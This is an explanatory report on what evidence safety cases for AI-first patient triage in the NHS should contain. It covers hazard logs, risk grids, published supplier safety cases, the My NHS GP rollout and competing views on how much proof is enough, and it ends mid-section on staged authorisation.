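# Safety cases for AI-first triage: what evidence should be required before software questions patients and routes their care

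## When software is the first to question a patient

Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care and from which service. Nurses do it when patients arrive at emergency departments, call handlers do it on telephone lines such as England's NHS 111, and GP receptionists do a version of it when patients call each morning. It is a narrower task than diagnosis. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation* (Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues, 2026), the protocol for an evaluation of AI tools for this work in the NHS, notes that staff at the first point of contact are often less concerned with naming a condition than with working out what the patient needs and who should deal with it. Triage produces a disposition, which is the recommended level of care, such as an emergency department, a same-day GP appointment, a pharmacy or self-care at home.

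Health services and technology companies have begun to hand triage to software, and increasingly to large language models (LLMs), which are trained on text and can hold an open conversation. In AI-first triage, software conducts the first interview and routes the patient before any clinician takes part. Anyone who uses such a system with patients needs grounds for believing it is safe. Engineers set out those grounds in a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. The people who build, buy and regulate triage software disagree about how much evidence the argument needs.

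### One patient and several destinations

The team that designs the NHS App, the health service's smartphone app in England, works with an invented patient called Alex. Clow and Hope, in *The NHS App, from digital front door to lifelong companion*, describe him as a 39-year-old who was recently diagnosed with type 2 diabetes and quit smoking six months ago. He has had a cough for four weeks and thinks it is getting worse. In their early prototype, Alex opens the app instead of ringing his surgery. The app already holds the essential facts about him. In a few minutes, he answers some questions, and the app refers him for diagnostic tests and prompts him to book an appointment straight away.

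A visit like this follows a fixed order. Alex reports a cough. The software asks how long he has had it, whether he brings up blood, and whether he is short of breath, because the answers would change the urgency. Some answers are red flags, which signal a possible emergency and should raise the urgency whatever else he has reported. When the software has enough answers, or runs out of questions, it chooses a disposition. It then routes him by offering an appointment slot, sending a message to the surgery, or telling him to go to A&E.

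For a lingering cough in a recent smoker, a GP appointment or a prompt test is a sensible result. But suppose Alex also became breathless overnight, and one of his calves is swollen and sore. Together, those symptoms can point to a blood clot that has travelled from the leg to the lungs, and he needs to go to A&E now. If the software never asks about his legs, and he sees no reason to mention them when discussing a cough, it may book him a test for next week. This would be under-triage, which means assigning a lower urgency than the patient's condition requires. Over-triage means assigning a higher urgency than the condition requires, such as sending Alex to A&E when he only has a cold.

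Reducing one of these errors tends to increase the other. Software that sent everybody to A&E would never under-triage anyone, but it would be useless. Designers therefore choose which error to risk more, and Shaw and colleagues note that the systems behind NHS 111 may err towards over-triage as a precaution when information is limited. Over-triage wastes a patient's time and lengthens the queue for everyone else, but an under-triaged patient may die at home after following the advice they were given.

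### Products that look alike on a phone

The term "AI triage" covers at least three kinds of product that a patient could easily mistake for one another.

The oldest type is the rule-based symptom checker. Its questions and the branches between them are written in advance, usually by clinicians, so the same answers always lead to the same disposition and a reviewer can trace how the program reached it. NHS 111 works largely this way, with call handlers and clinicians still taking part in some cases. The NHS App already uses a simpler version. According to NHS England's *Contact your GP surgery in the NHS App*, the ordinary online form directs patients who enter a red-flag symptom to seek acute care, and every other form goes to the practice, where a health professional reads it and decides what to do. Fixed rules can cover only the situations their writers foresaw. Shaw and colleagues also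 mention forms built on illogical or inappropriate decision trees, which cause difficulty even for confident users.

In AI intake, by contrast, the software interviews the patient, summarises the answers and may suggest an urgency, and then a person decides. Several products sold to GP practices, including Klinik and Patchs, are advertised as AI-enabled. Shaw and colleagues write that tools of this type combine machine learning with rule-based clinical logic, and draw on the patient's request, the medical record and the capacity of local services. They add that final decisions remain subject to human review.

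An LLM service that routes patients itself leaves that person out. The model questions the patient and gives the disposition, and the patient acts on it. Shaw and colleagues report that fully automated triage of any sort is not yet widespread in the NHS and still raises unresolved questions about regulation, safety and liability. But general chatbots informally give this kind of advice every day, when people type in a symptom and ask whether it can wait.

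Real products do not always fit these descriptions. Smart Triage, made by the British company Rapid Health, is now available in the NHS App to more than a million patients. Most practices put online requests into an inbox for a receptionist or doctor to sort, typically with a target of 24 hours. With Smart Triage, patients describe their symptoms, are instantly triaged to a type of appointment and book it themselves, according to the NHS Innovation Accelerator's *24/7 GP appointment booking is now live in the NHS App*. The Accelerator, which supports the company, attributes this to "AI developed by clinicians" and does not specify an LLM. Because a product can route patients on its own without being a chatbot, and one built on an LLM can leave every decision to a doctor, a buyer has to ask separately how the software reaches its advice and whether anyone with clinical training sees the case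 before the patient acts.

### The demand behind the front door

In October 2023, GP practices in England received 2.7 million submissions through online consultation systems, the web forms and apps patients use to write to their surgery. In October 2025 they received 8.3 million, of which 5.5 million were clinical and most of the rest administrative (NHS England, 2025). Some of the latest growth is due to policy, because NHS England has asked every practice since 1 October 2025 to keep its online route open throughout working hours. Submissions reached 9.8 million in June 2026 (NHS England, 2026). *Submissions via Online Consultation Systems in General Practice, July 2026* (NHS England, 2026) reports 9.5 million for the following month, 6.1 million of them clinical, even with only partial data from three suppliers.

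These are counts of submissions, and one person can send several. Patients also still phone their practices, which took 31 million calls in October 2025, more than three for every online request (NHS England, 2025).

At this volume, even a small error rate produces many errors. If one in a thousand of July's clinical submissions had concealed an emergency, and software triaging all of them had missed one emergency in twenty, the software would have advised about 300 people to wait. Both rates are illustrative assumptions, and much of the argument about evidence is over what the real rates are.

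Many people take their symptoms to a general chatbot before they contact the NHS. OpenAI reported in January 2026 that more than 230 million people worldwide were asking ChatGPT about health and wellness each week, though this is the company's own count and includes many questions that aren't about symptoms. It launched a dedicated service, ChatGPT Health, the same month, and researchers have since tested how well the service judges urgency. In March 2026 the trade magazine Pulse reported that England's chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, had warned that GPs increasingly have to begin consultations by "undoing" incorrect information that patients have got from AI (*'GP in your pocket' AI function necessary to meet patient demand*).

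### My NHS GP

The British government plans to meet this demand with its own triage tool. Its 10 Year Health Plan, published in July 2025, called the tool "My NHS GP" and described it as a doctor in every patient's pocket. For non-urgent care, it would take a patient's account of their worries or symptoms, ask the right follow-up questions and give personalised guidance. Restricting the tool to non-urgent care is hard because nobody knows whether a request is urgent until a person or software has triaged it. A patient like Alex, with his swollen calf, would start with the same tool as everyone else.

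The reasons for building it are partly financial. Liz Clow, NHS England's digital products director, told a conference in March 2026 that demand was here to stay and that "the money isn't there" to meet it in the old ways. She and her colleague Rachel Hope have also said that 40% of people who visit a GP or A&E could be served elsewhere. At the time of the conference, the project involved only a couple of practices that were already buying AI triage, and it used technology from outside suppliers. In a written parliamentary answer that month, the health minister Zubir Ahmed (2026) described a pilot in one area, with three more to follow by the end of the 2026/27 financial year.

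In July 2026, NHS England announced in *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times and improve care* that the tool would reach more than 200,000 patients within 12 months and every NHS App user by April 2028. Three in four people in England have the app. The first 200,000 patients will be in London, according to *NHS App AI triage tool pilot highlights benefits*, from the health technology outlet HTN. NHS England's *NHS App Roadmap*, last edited on 22 July 2026, lists a trial across London as current work, alongside "exploring ways" to extend AI-assisted triage to the whole country. Patients will still be able to contact their practice by the existing routes.

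NHS England describes a tool that adapts its questions to the patient's earlier answers. It can point people to a GP appointment, a pharmacy, A&E, a community service or self-care advice. It "either directs them to the most appropriate service" or gives clinicians the information they need to prioritise care, which is closer to AI-first triage, at least for some patients. HTN's account of the pilot describes only AI intake. The tool asked questions, sometimes requested photographs, and wrote a summary. A clinician reviewed the summary, and the patient then heard about next steps by phone or text message.

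Clow and Hope wrote in May 2026 that the app's triage "will include clinical review", but no clinician appears between Alex's answers and his referral in their walk-through. The walk-through shows only an illustrative prototype, and a review may happen out of sight. Still, the announcement leaves open which patients, if any, the national version will send to a pharmacy or advise to rest at home without a clinician reading their answers. It also names neither the supplier nor the type of model. A safety case needs these basic facts because software that routes patients unsupervised requires much more evidence than a note-taking assistant.

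The announcement rests on one pilot, at Wealden Ridge Medical Partnership, a rural practice in Sussex with 23,000 patients across four sites. The number of people queuing on the phone fell by 29%, and NHS England says patient satisfaction did not fall. Ragu Rajan, a GP partner there, said the tool had not replaced the doctors' judgement and had given them back the time to use it. A shorter queue is a gain for a practice whose patients struggle to get through. But Pulse, in *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool*, pointed out that NHS England had not published how many patients used the tool, whether demand had simply moved from the telephone to the app, or whether the practice's total workload went down.

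The announcement contains no safety results either. It gives no count of patients whom the tool judged non-urgent but who turned out to need urgent care, and no comparison with the receptionists and GPs who previously sorted patients. The 29% cannot substitute for these results, because a patient whom the software wrongly tells to stay at home leaves the phone queue just as one sent to the right place does. The published figures for Smart Triage have the same gap. The Accelerator lists waits for an appointment cut from 11 days to three, 47% fewer calls at peak hours and happier clinicians, but nothing on missed emergencies.

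When asked how the government would ensure the accuracy of AI triage in the app, the minister, Ahmed (2025), promised stringent clinical safety standards and rigorous evaluation. The public may want to see the results first, since only 49% of respondents to a Health Foundation survey said they would use My NHS GP.

One independent evaluation, by Shaw and colleagues at Oxford and RAND Europe, is under way. Its main audience is the Department of Health and Social Care and NHS England. The team starts from the premise that evidence on AI triage at first contact is limited, since much of the research concerns hospitals and often describes hoped-for benefits. They plan interviews, workshops and a literature review, and will draw up a framework that local services could use to evaluate and monitor these tools. The framework should help whoever eventually measures how often the tools miss an emergency,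 though measuring this is not among the study's stated aims. The team expects to finish by the end of January 2027, about halfway through the year in which the tool is due to reach its first 200,000 patients.

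## How a safety case for a triage system is built

A safety case works down from a single claim to the evidence for it. The top claim is that the system is acceptably safe. Its context limits the claim to specific patients, symptoms, a version of the software and the staff who support it. The top claim is broken into sub-claims, each narrow enough to check. An argument explains why the top claim follows if the sub-claims hold, and each sub-claim rests on evidence, such as a test, a clinical study or an audit of records. Engineers often draw this structure as a tree of boxes.

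The argument is the easiest part to leave out. A folder with a security test, a training manual and a list of clinical advisers contains plenty of evidence, but nobody could work out from it why Alex, with his swollen calf, would end up in A&E. Once the steps of the argument are written down, a reviewer can challenge them by rejecting a piece of evidence, or by accepting all of it and pointing to a missing sub-claim.

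### From oil platforms to GP surgeries

British regulators developed the safety case for industries in which one accident can kill many people. Nuclear operators wrote safety cases early on, and chemical plants followed in the 1980s. In 1988 an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in the North Sea killed 167 people, and Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that every offshore operator submit a safety case to the regulator. Until then, inspectors had relied heavily on fixed rules. Under the new system, the operator, who knew the installation best, had to show how it could fail and why its protections were enough.

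English health IT adopted the idea in 2009 through two standards, now called DCB0129 and DCB0160. DCB0129 applies to manufacturers and DCB0160 to the organisations that deploy their products. There are two standards because the same product can be safe in a surgery that reads its inbox every hour but dangerous in one that reads it every evening. Each side has to assess the risks, keep a hazard log, write a safety case report and appoint a clinical safety officer, a clinician trained in risk management who is responsible for the work. A symptom checker may also count as a medical device, according to the NHS Innovation Service's *Your guide to innovation in the NHS*, and that brings separate duties. ISO 14971, the international standard for managing device risk, does not require a clinical safety officer and lets manufacturers keep their files private. DCB0129 requires the manufacturer to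 share its safety case report with the organisation deploying the product, according to the AI and Digital Regulations Service.

Both standards are still active in their 2018 versions, as NHS England's *Clinical risk management* (2018) confirms for DCB0160. For now, the law requires health and care bodies only to "have regard to" them, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, although NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* tells developers that the work is "legally required". Legal changes that took effect in July 2025 and February 2026 allow future versions to require compliance and to bind IT companies directly.

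NHS England consulted on those future versions until 11 September 2026. It accepts that AI brings new risks which the current standards "do not adequately address". It held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers and safety officers, who wanted the standards to stay mandatory and thought current compliance checks were insufficient. A company that builds triage on an LLM today therefore writes its safety case to a standard that predates such products, and may find that nobody checks it closely.

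### Scoring what could go wrong

The hazard log is the running record of what could harm patients, how likely and severe each harm is, and the controls for it. To fill it, a team goes through the service step by step and asks what would happen if, for example, a patient typed "chest pain" into a box that no rule checks, or the practice closed before anyone opened the message. The team then scores each hazard, adds controls and scores it again to get the residual risk.

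The scores come from a grid. The one below is from *Clinical Safety Case Report* (Harrison, 2023), a safety case for a group of GP practices in Kent. Other NHS suppliers use much the same grid.

| Severity of harm | Very low likelihood | Low likelihood | Medium likelihood | High likelihood | Very high likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Significant | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
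| Considerable | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Major | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Catastrophic | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

"Considerable" covers a severe injury to one patient who should recover in the short term, "major" covers the death or permanent incapacity of one patient, and "catastrophic" covers the same harm to several. A risk scored 1 is acceptable. A risk scored 2 is acceptable if reducing it further would be impractical or the cost would outweigh the benefit. A risk scored 3 is undesirable, and a team may accept it only when further reduction is impractical. If the score is 4, the team must remove the hazard or add controls. A risk scored 5 is unacceptable.

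### A service with a million interviews

Take an imaginary service that conducts 1 million interviews a year, in which 1% of callers have an emergency. It meets 10,000 emergencies a year. Each percentage point of sensitivity, the share of true emergencies that the system identifies as emergencies, is therefore worth 100 patients. Its makers might write this top claim:

*For adults who report a new symptom to a participating practice through the app, version 1.0 of the service misses no more emergencies than the practice's existing triage, and sends no more people to A&E unnecessarily.*

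This claim defines "acceptably safe" by comparison, so somebody must first find out how many emergencies receptionists and nurses miss now. The makers could instead set a fixed limit, such as a sensitivity of 99%, at which the service would still miss 100 of 10,000 emergencies a year. They also need evidence for the claim's context. If the claim covers only adults, they must show that the service detects when a mother is typing about her baby.

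Six sub-claims could support it:

| Sub-claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The interview asks about the relevant red flags | Clinicians' review of the questions against a list of must-not-miss conditions; tests with actors who mention a danger sign only when asked; audits of real interviews |
| The software assigns a safe urgency | A comparison of its dispositions with what hospital, ambulance and death records show happened to the same patients |
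| Patients understand the advice and act on it | Tests of the wording with patients; follow-up of whether people sent to A&E went, and how soon |
| Uncertain cases reach a person in time | The number of emergencies among cases the software did and did not refer; waiting times for review, including at night and during surges |
| The service works across patient groups | The results above, broken down by age, sex, ethnicity, language, disability and confidence with technology |
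| The service detects its misses after launch | Routine matching of interviews to later emergency care and deaths; a trial run to see whether the process finds misses the team already knows about |

The argument linking them follows the patient's path, and small losses at each step add up. Suppose the interview draws out the danger signs in 98% of emergencies, the software assigns the right urgency in 97% of those, and 95% of the patients it then sends to A&E actually go. Only about 90% make it through all three steps, so roughly 970 of the 10,000 patients do not get to A&E as they should. Human review can recover some of them, but only the ones the software refers. The sub-claim about patient groups applies to every step, since an average of 97% can hide a much lower rate for people who describe their symptoms in a second language.

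A complete case would add claims about lost messages, outages and mistaken identity, which fill many rows of real hazard logs. The row below covers a missed heart attack, using rates assumed for illustration.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hazard | The software tells a patient who is having a heart attack that the problem can wait |
| Possible causes | The patient reports jaw pain, indigestion or tiredness, and the software does not ask about the heart; the patient answers "no" to chest pain because it feels like pressure; the software attributes the symptoms to known acid reflux |
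| Harm | Delayed treatment, leading to death or lasting heart damage |
| Initial risk | Medium likelihood (1 in 5 heart attacks missed), major severity: score 3 |
| Controls | A fixed set of heart questions for any adult with pain between the jaw and the navel, breathlessness or sweating; a rule that the language model cannot override, which sends positive answers to 999; an immediate call from a clinician when answers conflict |
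| Evidence for the controls | Tests with unusual presentations; matching of interviews to hospital records of heart attacks in the following week |
| Residual risk | Low likelihood (1 in 25 heart attacks missed), major severity: score 3 |
| Status and owner | Open; clinical safety officer; review after every miss and every change of model |

The score means little without the numbers in brackets, although including them is not normal practice. If 500 of the 10,000 emergencies are heart attacks, missing 1 in 25 means missing 20 patients a year. Measured against all heart attacks, that is a "low" likelihood, which gives a score of 3. Measured against all interviews, it is 1 in 50,000, which a team could fairly call "negligible" and score as an acceptable 2. Over a year of operation, at least one miss is practically certain, which gives an unacceptable 5. The grid describes likelihood in words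 such as "possible" and does not specify what to measure it against. Severity has a similar problem. Software with a gap in its questions repeats the same mistake with everyone who has the same symptoms, whereas a tired nurse's mistake harms one patient, and this repetition could move the hazard from "major" to "catastrophic".

### The extra argument for machine learning

Clinicians can check a decision tree line by line, but not a trained model. In 2021 Richard Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York published a method for arguing that such models are safe, called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). Each of its six stages produces part of the safety argument and the evidence for that part.

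For the missed heart attack, the team would first state what the model does within the whole service and which hazards it can cause. It would then turn "do not miss heart attacks" into measurable requirements, such as a minimum sensitivity and the same disposition whether a patient writes "crushing pain" or "my chest feels funny". Next, it would show that its data include enough women, older people and patients with diabetes, whose heart attacks more often lack the classic chest pain, and it would withhold some cases from the developers. The team would then train the model, giving reasons for its choices, and test it on the withheld cases. The last stage covers deployment, because a model that passed its tests may behave differently in an app used by real patients.

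AMLAS suits a developer who trains a model for one task and controls the data. A company that builds triage on another firm's LLM usually cannot inspect the training data, and its supplier may replace the model. The company can still write the requirements, build its own test cases and check each new version. But it cannot make the argument about training data, so it needs stronger evidence from testing and real use.

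### What published safety cases contain

Harrison's report covers eConsult, a fixed-question online form that GP practices use widely. Patients choose a problem and answer a questionnaire. If they trigger a red flag, the form stops and directs them to urgent care. Otherwise, in the Kent arrangement, a central team of nurses triages the answers. Harrison, a safety engineer at an outside firm, wrote the practices' DCB0160 case in 2023 and attached eConsult's DCB0129 case from 2021. Neither case describes an LLM, and a clinician reads every clinical request that doesn't trigger a red flag.

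The eConsult document states who the form is for, excludes life-threatening emergencies, and describes how clinicians write the questions and how a pool of 26 outside specialists criticises them. Its log lists 76 hazards, many of which began as real incidents. One was that the neck-pain questions could have missed a heart attack. The team rated the likelihood medium and the severity considerable, for a risk score of 3. It immediately added "any pain that moves into your neck or jaw" to the opening warning, began adding chest-pain questions, and rescored the hazard as a 2.

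The document does not report how often the form recognises an emergency (its sensitivity), what happened to the patients whom the red flags stopped or let through, or how results differed between patient groups. Clinicians' review of the questions is evidence for the first of the six sub-claims above, and the incident log is partial evidence for the last. The other four rest mostly on design and judgement. For instance, the new score for neck pain depends on the likelihood having dropped to "very low", but the log contains no test showing that it had.

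eConsult relied on how few complaints it had received rather than on measurements. It counted 51 incident reports in about 8 million consultations, or one in 157,000, and stated that "no patient harm had occurred as a direct consequence" of using the platform. The same document elsewhere gives the number of consultations as 16 million. The Kent practices reported more than 28,000 consultations and no recorded safety incidents. But an incident report exists only if someone learns what happened to the patient, connects it with the form and writes it up. Another row in eConsult's log concerns a calf-pain questionnaire that did not ask whether the patient had recently given birth, although recent childbirth raises the risk of a clot. The team discussed it at "a Serious Incident to investigate maternal death" and withdrew the questionnaire. The log does not establish that the form contributed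 to the death. Still, "direct consequence" is the wrong test for triage, because bad advice from a form harms patients by delaying their care.

Other evidence suggests that low incident counts miss much of the harm. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates risks to patients across England, visited general practices and heard from staff about harm from missed or delayed care. HSSIB's *Patient and staff concerns over GP online consultation tools* includes a delayed cancer diagnosis in a woman whose practice told her she "had to" use an online tool. Digital Health News' *Patient harm linked to GP tech is 'underreported', says report* quotes a reply from an NHS England spokesperson, who called safety incidents "extremely rare". If staff underreport harm, a count of reports cannot show whether incidents are that rare.

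Some of eConsult's scores also rely on lenient ratings. It rated the general hazard that "potentially serious health condition is not identified" as low likelihood and considerable severity, which gives a score of 2. But a missed serious condition can kill, and a single death counts as major severity on the same scale, which would raise the score to 3. Another hazard, that patients could dismiss a red-flag warning and submit the form anyway, initially scored 3. It has no residual score in the log, although according to the accompanying text no hazard scores above 2.

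NHS England's digital team judged a related hazard, "errors in triage algorithms", far more severely. Its model summary of hazards for practices, *Digital total triage* (NHS England and NHS Improvement, 2021), puts this hazard in its highest band, "extreme". The summary considers automated triage and uses a different scale, so the two ratings aren't directly comparable. It also tells commissioners to ask suppliers how they check, validate and monitor their algorithms for accuracy. eConsult's published case gives no results from such checks.

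A second published case is more open about the remaining risk. It covers a simple web form, also called triage, that iPlato sells to GP practices to sort requests into medical, administrative and prescription queries. *Clinical Safety Case Report* (Leyland and Moore, 2025) lists 77 hazards, 12 of which remain at level 3 (undesirable). These 12 include patients using the form for an urgent problem and patients picking the wrong category. iPlato's controls did not lower their scores, and the company marks them as "transferred", meaning each practice has to manage them.

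Practices do receive clinical problems on administrative forms. Caroline Delves, a GP in Norfolk, told Pulse that after the contract change of October 2025 her surgery received an administrative form about a five-week-old baby who was lethargic and vomiting. eConsult had scored this hazard as a 1 after adding a warning page. Pulse did not name the supplier of the Norfolk form, but the case shows that a warning can do little to deter a worried parent who wants an answer.

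Leyland and Moore conclude that the products are "effective and safe with few clinical hazards". They support this with descriptions of software testing and risk management, but give no figures on triage accuracy or patient outcomes. Outsiders can see the detailed evidence only if the company grants access. Leyland and Moore also suggest that the risk is not necessarily greater than with non-digital methods, which may be true, but they offer no comparison.

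### Paperwork for a decision already made

In September 2006 an RAF Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had recently drawn up a safety case for the aircraft for the Ministry of Defence. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that careful work on the safety case would have exposed the danger. The people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years, and the safety case came to document what they already believed.

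Critics of safety cases still cite the Nimrod review because the fault it found is nearly built into the method. An author who has to argue that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is. By the time a triage company writes its report, it has usually built the product and may have signed the contract. *How tick-box compliance risks patients' lives* (Mawson, 2026), written by a clinical safety officer who runs a consultancy, argues that tick-box compliance exists among both the developers of digital health products and the organisations that adopt them. The Kent report slightly resembles the Nimrod reasoning when it opens by describing eConsult as an established product that many practices already use, since long use is reassuring only if somebody was in a position to notice the failures.

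Defenders of the method answer that even a bad safety case shows its gaps in writing, where an independent reviewer can find them. Much then depends on how independent the reviewer is. At iPlato, the chief financial officer gives final approval to the safety documents. In Kent, outside engineers wrote the report and an NHS England regional medical director approved it, but so did the network's clinical director, a GP who had been eConsult's chief medical officer and safety officer in 2021. National review is more independent. Under NHS England's *Clinical Safety* (2025), a set of requirements for suppliers, NHS England's own Clinical Safety Group issues an authority to release. But a reviewer who sees only the company's documents can find gaps in the argument, not a missed emergency that nobody recorded.

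For that reason, safety engineers also ask those writing a safety case to record the evidence against each claim. Haddon-Cave suggested the name "risk case", to shift attention from proving safety to finding danger. In the imaginary service, the page on safe urgency would list every known miss, the patient groups too small to judge, and the result that would make the team withdraw the claim. Any safety case for an online form should include HSSIB's interviews and the case of the Norfolk baby alongside the low incident count. This costs little, but a company with a product to sell has reason to resist it, so buyers may have to demand it.

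Regular revision is the other safeguard. iPlato reviews its report every six months, and eConsult changed its questions after incidents. NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* adds that incidents often matter beyond one practice and should be reported to the manufacturer, the commissioner and a national reporting system. But a team can revise a document repeatedly without questioning its main claim. In early 2019 eConsult found that its questions on leg joints could miss a clot. It updated them, rated the remaining likelihood "very low" and marked the hazard as ready to close. The calf-pain questionnaire's missing question about childbirth was discovered later. Trouble with breathing appears in the log in 2016, 2019, 2020 and 2021, and each time the team added questions. After the second or third entry, the team should have re-examined its general claim that the form asks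 about the right red flags. Re-examining that claim is more pressing with an LLM, because a new version of the model can change how it handles every symptom at once, including those on which the old version had passed its tests.

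## The main views on how much evidence is enough

Neither of the two English standards sets a minimum sensitivity or study size, so somebody has to judge when the evidence in a safety case is strong enough for patients to rely on the software. Doctors, officials and researchers give roughly four answers. Some want proof before launch, some would accept software that does no worse than the present arrangements, some would extend permission in stages, and some would let software ask the questions but leave the routing to a clinician. These answers overlap, and several of the people and organisations below hold more than one.

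Few people in this debate defend the current rules. Between December 2025 and February 2026, a commission set up by the UK's medical device regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), invited views on healthcare AI. Of the 761 respondents, 73% disagreed that the present framework is sufficient to ensure safety, according to HTN's *National commission into AI regulation highlights shared accountability, post-market surveillance, innovation* (2026). The respondents chose to take part, so the figure describes people already interested in the subject.

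### Proof first

The strictest view is that software should not triage patients on its own until researchers have shown that it is safe with undifferentiated patients, people who arrive with a symptom that nobody has yet assessed. Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026) argue this in *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, writing that for autonomous triage "the evidence of safety does not yet exist". They do not object to tools that help clinicians, and they accept that LLMs know a great deal of medicine. Eight of the 13 authors list a company, Atman Labs, among their affiliations, although they declare no conflict of interest. If the company builds clinical software, it could gain from tests that its rivals' chatbots fail.

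Their argument starts from the point that missing a serious illness does far more harm than sending someone to A&E unnecessarily. Suppose that missing a blood clot is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary trip. To do the least harm overall, the software should send Alex to A&E whenever his chance of having a clot is above 1 in 101, or about 1%, even though he very probably has something milder. The figure of 100 is only an illustration, but Sivanathan and colleagues put the real difference at "orders of magnitude" when they compare a missed brain haemorrhage with an unnecessary scan. Developers train LLMs to predict the most probable continuation of a text and then to give answers that people like. Neither kind of training teaches a model to weigh errors like this, or to look for the one fact that a patient has not mentioned.

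They also argue that the successes reported so far come from the wrong patients. In one clinic study, staff ruled out anyone who needed emergency care before the software began its interviews, so the study could not measure how often the software misses emergencies. Other researchers excluded the cases in which the software was least confident, or gave it histories that doctors had already taken and written up.

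Sivanathan and colleagues therefore want testers to withhold information from the software. A simulated Alex would know about his swollen calf but mention it only if asked, and the testers would vary how much he volunteered to see when the software went wrong. They would score the software's actions and ignore its explanation of its reasoning. A missed emergency would lower its score far more than a false alarm, but false alarms would still count against it, because software that refers everyone whenever it is unsure "has replaced one indiscriminate rule with another".

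The simulated patients need testing too. Clinicians should be unable to tell simulated transcripts from real ones. Rare and dangerous conditions should appear as often, and in as many forms, as they do in real patients. Most importantly, a system's results with simulated patients should predict its results with real ones. Until the last two criteria are met, Sivanathan and colleagues regard a good score as a minimum requirement, "not a warrant for deployment".

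An April 2026 editorial in *Nature Medicine* complained more broadly that claims of clinical impact for medical AI were becoming more common despite "no clear agreement on what level of evidence should be required" to make them credible (quoted in Tangermann, *Top Medical Journal Publishes Searing Article Warning Against Medical AI*). According to Brady's *Nature editorial calls for scientific evidence validating medical AI*, it calls for evidence that matches the strength of the claim and for AI to meet the same standard as new drugs. Even a claim to save staff time should rest on studies showing that the tool causes no delay, burden or unintended harm. By that standard, a claim that AI triage shortens phone queues would need more evidence than the figures from the one Sussex pilot practice, and a claim that it routes patients safely would need stronger evidence still.

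Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Triage in Primary Care* that none of the 22 studies in a recent review of AI-supported triage used real patient data from routine general practice. Most came from hospitals. GP practices receive free-text messages from people with several illnesses, staff may be too busy to read them promptly, and staff sometimes overrule the software. Alamoudi and colleagues want trials that randomly assign whole practices to use a tool or not, or studies that compare trends before and after launch with those at practices without the tool. They also want results for each patient group and suggest, as an example, that a gap in sensitivity of more than 5% between groups should trigger a review of the model.

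Such trials use the software on real patients before anyone has proved it safe. People who want proof first can accept this because a trial has a limited number of patients, a comparison group and someone counting the cases the software misses. They object to a general launch without a trial first.

A practical objection to requiring published studies is that by the time one appears, the company has usually replaced the model, so enthusiasts can blame any poor results on the old version. The American cardiologist Eric Topol, in *The Paradox of Medical AI Implementation*, acknowledges the delay but argues that those who believe the new model is better should prove it and publish quickly as a preprint. For software that makes diagnoses or treatment decisions, he wants large prospective studies, ideally randomised, in which independent reviewers judge what happened to the patients. He points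 to the self-driving car company Waymo, which began in 2009 and took more than 15 years to show that its cars had far fewer serious accidents than human drivers.

### No worse than what patients have now

The second view starts with patients who give up trying to reach their GP practice by phone. The Health Foundation's *Half of the public avoided contacting their GP about a health concern* (2026) reports a December 2025 poll in which 48% of the public said they had delayed or avoided contacting their practice about a health problem in the past year. Of those who stayed away, 30% doubted that they would get a suitable appointment, 17% expected too much trouble getting through and 14% feared that the practice would not take them seriously, according to Clinical Services Journal's article of the same title. Some of them had trivial complaints, but anyone with an emergency got no triage, and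 practices do not file incident reports about patients who never reached them.

NHS England and ministers defend My NHS GP mainly on these grounds. Jim Mackey, NHS England's chief executive, told Pulse that the tool would get patients to the best service first time, so those who most needed a GP appointment could have one sooner. The health secretary, James Murray, said he was "certain" that the technologies he had chosen would get patients to the right care faster. The government has also promised that the NHS App will be "a full front door to the entire NHS" by 2028, a pledge Full Fact tracks in *Is the government on track to make the NHS App*. NHS England's digital director has said there is no money to meet demand in the old ways.

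These statements imply a comparison with existing triage, like the top claim of the imaginary service, but none sets an explicit standard of evidence. Developers reason similarly. iPlato's safety case suggested that its online form was not necessarily riskier than non-digital methods, and Smart Triage's backers point to shorter waits for an appointment. A supporter could add that practices do not need a clinical trial before letting a new receptionist sort calls.

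The comparison can even favour software that makes more mistakes. Take 10,000 people with an emergency, and suppose the following rates, which are invented for illustration:

| | Phone and reception | AI-first triage |
|---|---|---|
| Give up before anyone or anything assesses them | 1,000 | 200 |
| Assessed | 9,000 | 9,800 |
| Under-triaged after assessment | 450 (5%) | 784 (8%) |
| Total who do not get the right advice | 1,450 | 984 |

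The software misjudges 8% of the emergencies it assesses, compared with 5% for the staff, but 466 fewer people go without the right advice when the software is used. On this view, a health service harms those 466 people by withholding the software until it is more accurate than the staff.

The total counts a patient who hangs up the same as one the software has told to wait. People who want proof first would dispute this, because a patient who hangs up knows that nobody has assessed the problem and may ring 999 when it gets worse, while a patient who has been falsely reassured may stay in bed.

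The alternative to the NHS tool may also be a general chatbot. In research by King's Health Partners (a partnership of London hospitals and a university) and two other bodies (2026), 15% of the public said they had used an AI chatbot for health advice instead of contacting a GP or another NHS service. One in five of those who had sought health advice from AI said it had not encouraged them to get a professional opinion. For these people, a tool with a hazard log and a link to their surgery could be an improvement even if it performs much worse than a careful nurse.

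### L-plates

The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare wants the regulator to allow new medical AI models into use under close supervision and tight limits. A model that proved safe with real patients would then receive fuller authorisation. The MHRA set up the commission, an independent body of doctors, regulators and AI specialists, in September 2025, and describes the proposal in *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026).

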